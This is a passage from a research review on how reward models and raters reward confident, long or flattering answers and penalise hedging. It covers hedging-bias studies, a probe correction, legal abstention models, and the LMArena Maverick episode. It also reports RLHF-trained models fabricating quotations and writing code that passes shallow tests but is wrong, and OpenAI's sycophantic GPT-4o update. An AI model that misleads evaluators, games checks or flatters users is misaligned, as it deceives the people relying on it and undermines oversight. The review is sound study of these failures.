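The human labels show a much milder pattern. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and emphatic phrases in four preference datasets used to train this reward model, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and OpenAI's summarisation data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than direct ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, and chose direct texts 9% more often than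 emphatic ones.

The raters were biased against hedging but not in favour of emphatic certainty. The evidence is only correlational, and hedged answers may also have contained less information. One of the four datasets is synthetic, judging by its name, so some labels may not have come from people.

Rewarding confident wording and penalising hedging would teach a chatbot different habits. If raters rewarded phrases like "I'm 100% certain", chatbots would learn to claim certainty, and a developer could search for those phrases and penalise them. Raters who dislike hedging teach a chatbot to leave out expressions of uncertainty, which is harder to spot because the resulting sentences look ordinary.

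Readers treat plain statements as confident. In a user study in the same paper, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening of an AI's reply, and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time and on plain ones about as often. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A chatbot can therefore mislead people about as easily by stating a wrong answer plainly as by claiming to be certain of it.

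Hedges can also be useful to readers. When the researchers prompted nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023 to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Both figures are low, but the hedges would help a reader decide which answers to check first.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The original GPT-3 and a version trained only to imitate good answers used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Llama 2 changed in the same direction between its original and RLHF versions. This suggests that RLHF caused the change, though the companies didn't necessarily use the datasets that the researchers examined.

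### Correct answers that sound unsure

Fein and colleagues ran a fuller test, with complete answers, on five reward models. Three were from Skywork's second generation, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

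The questions came from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and mixed reasoning tasks. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with both stated directly and then with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct one. The hedge lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. (The paper writes "22.6%", but its figures for each model are in points.)

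They then tried to remove the bias without retraining. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over many hedged answers, did the same for the direct versions of those answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to hedging. For a new answer with representation h, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

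h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here p is the hedging direction scaled to length 1, and p · h measures how far the answer's representation points along it. The model then scores h′ instead of h. This method, called a linear probe correction, needed only about 500 to 1,200 example questions from each collection.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge, before | After correction | Hedged correct answer beat direct wrong one, before | After correction |
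|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 | 46% | 72% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 | 53% | 74% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 | 28% | 60% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 | 40% | 49% |

The last two columns are simple averages over the four collections. The leading reward model ranked the correct answer first about 73% of the time when both answers were direct, but less than half the time when the correct one was hedged. On the mathematics questions, it scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged correct one almost three quarters of the time. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, but only because it was already near chance on these questions.

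Before the correction, the reward models also preferred direct wording on questions they got wrong. In mathematics, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version in only 0.7% of cases. After the correction, it did so in 60%.

The correction had little effect on accuracy on RewardBench 2, changing it by at most 0.6 points for the four newer models and lowering it by 2.2 points for the OpenAssistant model. In the 257 cases where the correction changed which answer a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as expressing more uncertainty than the previously preferred ones (3.29 against 2.40 out of 10). The probe had learned from a single hedging phrase, so it is encouraging that the correction affected other expressions of uncertainty.

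However, the correction can go too far. In a separate test, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured how well the label a reward model scored highest correlated with the model's accuracy. Removing all of the confidence signal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model. Removing half of the signal left the Skywork model's correlation about the same. Part of that model's preference for confident wording evidently reflected its accuracy.

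Agreement with the user was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the models favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. The same kind of correction sometimes reduced this agreement with wrong answers, but it also reduced useful agreement. On the mathematics questions, it made the Allen Institute's model accept more of the users' wrong suggestions (89%, up from 76%). It also made the model accept far fewer correct suggestions on the mathematics questions it would have got wrong alone (28%, down from 96%).

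### Reward models and people on the same pairs

Fein and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the answers, so their results can't show whether the reward models penalise hedging more than their raters did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared models with people on the same pairs of answers for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

Asking a language model to add a feature such as jargon to an answer can also change other things, such as its grammar or rhythm. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. Comparing these two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because GPT-4o's unintended changes affect both. They made 100 pairs for each feature and tested four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork collection of preference data. They also tested Gemini 2.5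 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three general-purpose language models used as judges ("LLM evaluators" in the paper).

Three people judged each pair. For four of the features, they were crowdworkers recruited through Prolific who had passed a screening test for AI tasks. For vagueness, three of the researchers judged the pairs because the questions were about language-processing research and needed specialist knowledge.

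The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Overall, reward models preferred the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs because the two often preferred the flattering version of different answers.

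The LLM evaluators favoured flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In Jha's test, AI judges agreed with crowdworkers slightly more than with experts, but these evaluators favoured flattery far more than the crowdworkers did. Preference labels supplied by such a model can therefore contain a bias that lay raters don't have. The evaluators may still have acquired this bias from human ratings during their own training, which can't be ruled out because their developers don't publish that data.

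The jargon result also depends on whose preferences the reward models are compared with. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from their training data, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was labelled as the better one 54.4% of the time. The reward models' 47.5% is close to that figure, while the Prolific workers' 20.9% is far lower. In ordinary data, jargon may come with a more knowledgeable answer, but in the rewritten pairs it appears without that advantage. A reward model that learned to favour jargon from ordinary data would still favour it in the rewritten pairs.

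The human judges in the vagueness test were researchers in the field, so the gap it found is between reward models and specialists. The judges had also designed the test and may have recognised which version was meant to be vague. The result therefore can't show that lay raters would have seen through vague answers.

To reduce the biases, the researchers retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to be, for example, longer, vaguer or more flattering. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, while the changes for length, lists and flattery were small enough to be due to chance. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Because the new pairs were partly AI-written, the results show that developers can change which answers a reward model scores highly without collecting new human labels.

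### When the right response is to decline

Many AI legal assistants answer questions using passages they find in a collection of documents. If the passages don't contain the answer, the correct response is to say so, and a reward model should score that response above an invented answer.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, first tested existing models on a general benchmark. On about 50 pairs of responses where the passages lacked the answer, Skywork-Reward-8B rarely (2% of the time) preferred the response that declined to answer. Two other specialist judges, Selene-1-Mini-8B and SFR-Judge-8B, preferred it 32% and 50% of the time. Where the passages did contain the answer, Skywork-Reward-8B preferred the substantive response 70% of the time. It therefore favoured answering more strongly when the passages lacked the answer,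 although both samples are small.

To train better models, the researchers built a legal dataset from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They paired each question with sets of ten passages, half of the sets omitting the passage that answered it, and had four language models respond. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked each response. When the answering passage was missing, responses that declined to answer ranked highest. When it was present, responses were ranked by whether they answered the question, whether the passages supported them, whether they were correct and whether they were complete, in that order.

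The researchers trained language models on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization and scored each response by the probability a trained model assigned to it. Training on the legal pairs barely helped at first. It raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on legal pairs from 59.3% to 61.9%, compared with 67.6% after training on general data with no legal content.

The problem was a difference in response length. Responses that declined to answer averaged about 12 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while the invented answers ranked below them averaged about 104. When declining was the wrong choice, the gap was similar but reversed, so length was a distracting clue. The researchers rewrote the short responses to be longer. Training on the rebalanced legal data raised accuracy to 81.8%, and combining it with the general data raised accuracy to 84.9%.

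Some of that gain may be artificial. The same small model used the same instructions to rewrite responses in both the training and the test pairs, so a trained model could have learned to recognise the rewrites. The result on the general benchmark is more convincing, because the researchers didn't rewrite its test pairs. Ministral-8B's preference there rose from 30% to 78% for declining when it should, and from 74% to 93% for answering when it could.

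Better judgement about when to answer carried over only partly to other areas of law. On yes-or-no questions about US housing statutes, training raised the Ministral model's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it had answered "yes" almost every time. On 117 US bar exam questions, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models had become better at checking an answer against a text, which helps less when a question requires weighing competing legal arguments. No lawyer checked the preference labels, but 91.7% of the pairs kept the same label when three other language models replaced GPT-OSS-120B as judges.

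### How much of the bias comes from lay raters

The case for attributing reward models' bias to their human raters is strongest for list formatting. People chose answers with lists about as often as the reward models did, and when only one answer had a list, the training labels favoured it 65.5% of the time.

Human labels and reward models both penalise hedging, and crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment also gave cautious answers the lowest quality ratings. But the reward models' bias was large, while the labels' was mild. The models that Fein and colleagues tested didn't all learn from the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, and nobody measured how strongly the newer models' own training labels penalised hedging. Lay labels could therefore explain why reward models penalise hedging without explaining most of the size of the penalty.

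Tests that varied answer length suggest that reward models do not simply inherit raters' preferences. The OpenAssistant model, which was trained on older preference data, scored a correct mathematics answer above a wrong one about half the time when the two were of similar length, and 84% of the time when the correct one was rewritten to be almost three times as long. This matches raters' known preference for long answers. The accuracy of the four newer models instead fell by 8 to 25 points when the correct answer was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

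Other preferences may come from the text that reward models are trained on. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to answers that resembled the writing of particular AI models, such as Llama and Qwen models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. AI models write most of the answers in preference data, so a reward model can learn to recognise a familiar style regardless of who supplied the labels.

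None of these experiments compares labels from experts and non-experts, so a bias that clearly came from human raters may not have come from their lack of expertise. Physicians, for example, might also prefer a colleague who sounds sure. MultiPref would allow a direct test, because crowdworkers and experts labelled the same pairs. A researcher could train one reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same language model, and then score the same answers with and without hedges. If the model trained on crowdworkers' labels penalised hedged correct answers much more, lack of expertise would be a likely cause. If both models penalised them equally, recruiting experts would not fix the problem, and developers would do better to correct the reward model directly or change the raters' instructions.

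## What happened when models were trained on non-expert approval

Scoring ready-made answers shows what a reward model prefers, but not what a chatbot learns to write when trained for high scores. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on people's approval, had people judge the models' answers before and after training, and checked which answers were correct. After training, people accepted the models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly any more accurate.

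Critics later found that the models could not see most of the relevant text during training in one of the two tasks, so researchers disagree about how well the result represents ordinary RLHF. Evidence from deployed chatbots rarely includes a record of which answers were correct.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Several readers with no time limit had decided which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The reading model was Llama 2 and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder, both small models with 7 billion parameters.

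Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, which another team had collected without a time limit. The other was trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can ask a question and pick the better of two chatbots' answers. These votes are the closest data in the experiment to ordinary lay preference labels.

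The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated human checking with a rule. In a pilot study, their evaluators had run about 2.4 tests per program, mostly on simple inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation among the evaluators (0.63). The correlation between correctness and the evaluators' verdicts was only 0.49.

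The evaluators were fairly capable. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They dismissed applicants who did badly in a training round and paid more for correct verdicts. Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after its training.

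These evaluators were short of time rather than expertise, so they weren't lay raters in the usual sense. The reading questions needed no specialist knowledge, and the students could program. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than anyone can read carefully in three minutes.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
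|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The last column covers only the roughly 100 questions in each row that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of errors that evaluators missed rose by 18 to 24 points after training.

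An evaluator errs by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one, so the first two columns of figures can be combined to estimate where the extra approval went. If accuracy had stayed the same, practically all of the 14.3-point increase in programming would have gone to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, about 8 of the 9.4 points would have gone to wrong answers. With the reward learned from similar arguments, approval of wrong answers would have risen by about 11 points, while approval of correct answers would have fallen by about 5. These figures are approximate because accuracy did change slightly.

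Evaluators put in no less effort after the model was trained. Readers used the full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most individual evaluators also got worse (71% to 90%, depending on the comparison), so the result isn't due to a few gullible people. The programming evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from ten students and was barely significant (p = 0.049).

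Wen and colleagues read the answers and found that both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. For a question about open-access journals, it produced a quotation full of economic figures, and the evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model was also less likely to switch from defending one answer to defending the other. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, which evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on running a few tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and was laid out clearly enough for the evaluator to see the mistake.

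The researchers also trained models directly on the answer key and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. This time accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. That suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, since the same training method worked with a good one. But on the reading task, the comparison slightly favors the answer key. Training on the key ignored the quality of the arguments, which were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "not sure". The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some evaluators may have rejected wrong answers without spotting the error.

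### The text that the reward model never saw

ICLR, the conference that published the paper, later published a critique of it by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They had set out to build on the experiment, and when they reran its code, they noticed that the trained reading model almost always gave the same letter, either A or B, whatever the question.

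The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that about 88% did not. That judgement is probably reasonable, since GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story. During training, the reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument.

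A reward model in that position can reward correctness only through how an argument reads. In the two-property model, this is close to setting a, the weight on correctness, to zero. If convincing arguments are as likely to be right as others, training then raises approval without changing accuracy, which is what Wen and colleagues found.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct, and marked for it which quotations really appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing.

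When they restored the cuts but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They couldn't tell whether the newer model or the new instructions caused that difference, because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days.

This shows that much of the original failure came from missing text, but not that people would have recognized the remaining wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, as they acknowledge. They also counted a model as exploiting the reward only if its accuracy fell while its reward rose. Wen and colleagues' weaker claim requires only that approval rise much more than accuracy.

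Their corrected reward model could also compare an argument with the story and distinguish invented quotations from real ones. A lay rater judging the two paracetamol answers has no source text in front of her, and she hasn't read the leaflet that would show which one is right.

In a reply included in the GreaterWrong post, the original team says that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, and that they never prompted the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded deception. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may do the same. They concede that where unintended deception begins is debatable.

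Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. One of its appendix tables does leave the story out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, and that model saw part of it. A reader couldn't have worked out from the table what was missing.

The reading results are too pessimistic as a forecast of a normal training run, because a developer who noticed that the reward model couldn't see the text would fix it. They are more useful as a demonstration of what happens when whoever judges the answers can't check them, which is often true of lay raters on specialist questions. Even then, the experiment reproduces a lack of information, and a lack of knowledge may have different effects.

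The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward also represented the evaluators well, because it checked the same simple things they did. But it did not come from preference labels, so the experiment is evidence about optimising for a shallow check and only indirectly about reward models.

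The problem also seems hard to detect automatically. A probe that reads a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' version of the probe did little better than chance on programs from the model they trained.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI added users' approval to the training of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, for an update that it later withdrew. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

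OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published guidelines, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

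Before release, the usual automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

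This resembles the problem with held-out crowd labels. OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing users, then judged the training partly by whether users were pleased. The people who disagreed used a different standard, and the company gave their doubts less weight than the users' approval.

In other respects the case fits the pattern poorly. The expert testers were model designers who knew OpenAI's guidelines well, and their doubts concerned the model's manner rather than factual errors, such as a wrong dose that a physician would catch. OpenAI did not report in either of its two accounts that the model's answers became less accurate. Someone who enjoys hearing that her business plan is brilliant may not have missed any factual error.

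OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. This implies that users would have disliked the behaviour over time, so their short-term approval was a poor guide even to what they wanted.

A thumbs-up also differs from a preference label because users rate a single reply, without pay and only when they choose to. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that training on user feedback has made deployed systems mislead people, but think this is weak evidence about RLHF with hired raters. Hired raters who judge replies to their own messages, as Anthropic's did, may still have some of the same weakness.

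OpenAI had no controlled comparison to report, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the thumbs data. It reversed the change quickly, having seen within two days of the full release that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Flattery is easy to notice in an ordinary conversation. If the same kind of training had made a chatbot slightly more likely to give a wrong interval between doses in a reassuring tone, far fewer users would have noticed and complained.

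### Maverick and the votes on LMArena

Chatbot Arena, renamed LMArena by April 2025, records which of two side-by-side answers large numbers of people choose. That month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's head of generative AI cited a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" in the launch announcement, which Willison reprinted in *Llama 4*. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public release soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard.

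Meta had mentioned the difference in fine print, describing the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality" (Tsai, *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*, 2025). LMArena said in a statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its rules. It also added the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

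The drop from second to 32nd may exaggerate the gap between the two versions, since The Decoder points out that the differences in score between models were often marginal. The two versions may also have differed in more than style. The votes don't record which answers were correct, so they can't show that voters preferred false statements. Many people ask the site for things like jokes or poems, where a livelier answer may be better.

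LMArena has a way of estimating how much style contributes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extend the Bradley–Terry formula with extra terms:

P(left answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m(left) − m(right) + g × z))

Here m is each model's strength, z measures how much the two answers differ in some feature of style, and g is the weight voters give that feature. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The calculation also includes terms for headings, bold text and lists. Fitting it to the votes estimates m and g together, and the adjusted ranking uses only m.

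Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a second version that adds emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment, using a Google model to classify the tone of each chatbot's answers. Length had a weight of 0.24, and no other feature had a weight larger than about 0.04. Chatbots with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emoji made almost no difference after adjustment for the other features, although people remember them as the mark of the experimental Maverick. In the adjusted rankings, that model and Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose.

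These adjustments can remove too much. On a reasoning problem, an answer that works through the steps is longer and also more likely to be right, so adjusting for length removes some of the credit for being right. Both teams call their analyses observational for this reason. The adjustments can also remove too little, because a voter who believes a confident false statement still raises the adjusted score of the model that wrote it. A developer could include the same terms when training a reward model and drop them when scoring answers. In the two-property model, that would reduce the weight on style without making raters better at noticing errors.

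Surge AI tried to measure voters' errors directly by reviewing 500 votes from the leaderboard. It disagreed with 52% of them and argues that voters choose an impressive answer over a correct one. Surge sells expert ratings, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public votes are unreliable. Disagreement at that rate also doesn't show that voters got facts wrong, because the two experts in MultiPref disagreed with each other about as often, and neither was necessarily wrong about a fact. Surge would need to separate votes for false answers from votes its staff disagreed with as a matter of taste.

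Surge AI has since built its own ranking, in which experts judge answers in their own fields to questions they asked weeks earlier. By then they often know how things turned out. The delay is a sensible way around raters' inability to tell at first sight which answer will hold up. However, Surge AI sells expert judgement, so its ranking is not independent evidence that experts judge better.

### What developers reward now

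The prediction about lay labels matters less if developers no longer train on them. OpenAI's May 2025 list of reward signals includes correctness as well as users' approval, so by then approval was one of several influences. OpenAI doesn't publish how much weight each signal gets, but the GPT-4o episode suggests that the weights matter a great deal, because the model became sycophantic even with the other signals in place.

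OpenAI kept using user feedback but said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test releases with volunteers, and take its own testers' impressions more seriously. It also said it would treat hallucination, meaning invented facts, as a possible reason to block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress. This change is more relevant to confident wrong answers than the promise to reduce flattery is.

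The automatic checks and professional raters that Lambert describes should also reduce the influence of missed errors, at least where the raters' profession matches the question. Wen and colleagues' comparison with the answer key supports checking answers automatically, but a model can learn to exploit a shallow check, as theirs did with the two-test reward.

Public votes still influence which models developers release. LMArena says it has run more than 300 pre-release tests of models, and it now sells AI laboratories evaluations based on people's feedback. The style-adjusted ranking is also still in use. A maintainer added Gemini 3.5 Flash to it after a Hugging Face user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the model was missing.

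One group of critics claimed that training on the site's data improved performance by 112%. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the critics measured this on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of test questions, not on the live votes.

Votes can shape a chatbot even if developers don't train on them. Releasing whichever version of a model wins the most votes is like using a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of sixteen answers, except that the choice is between whole models. If the versions are about equally accurate, the winner will be the one whose style voters prefer. If one version became more appealing by sounding surer about things it gets wrong, the votes alone wouldn't reveal that, even if experts supplied every label used in training.
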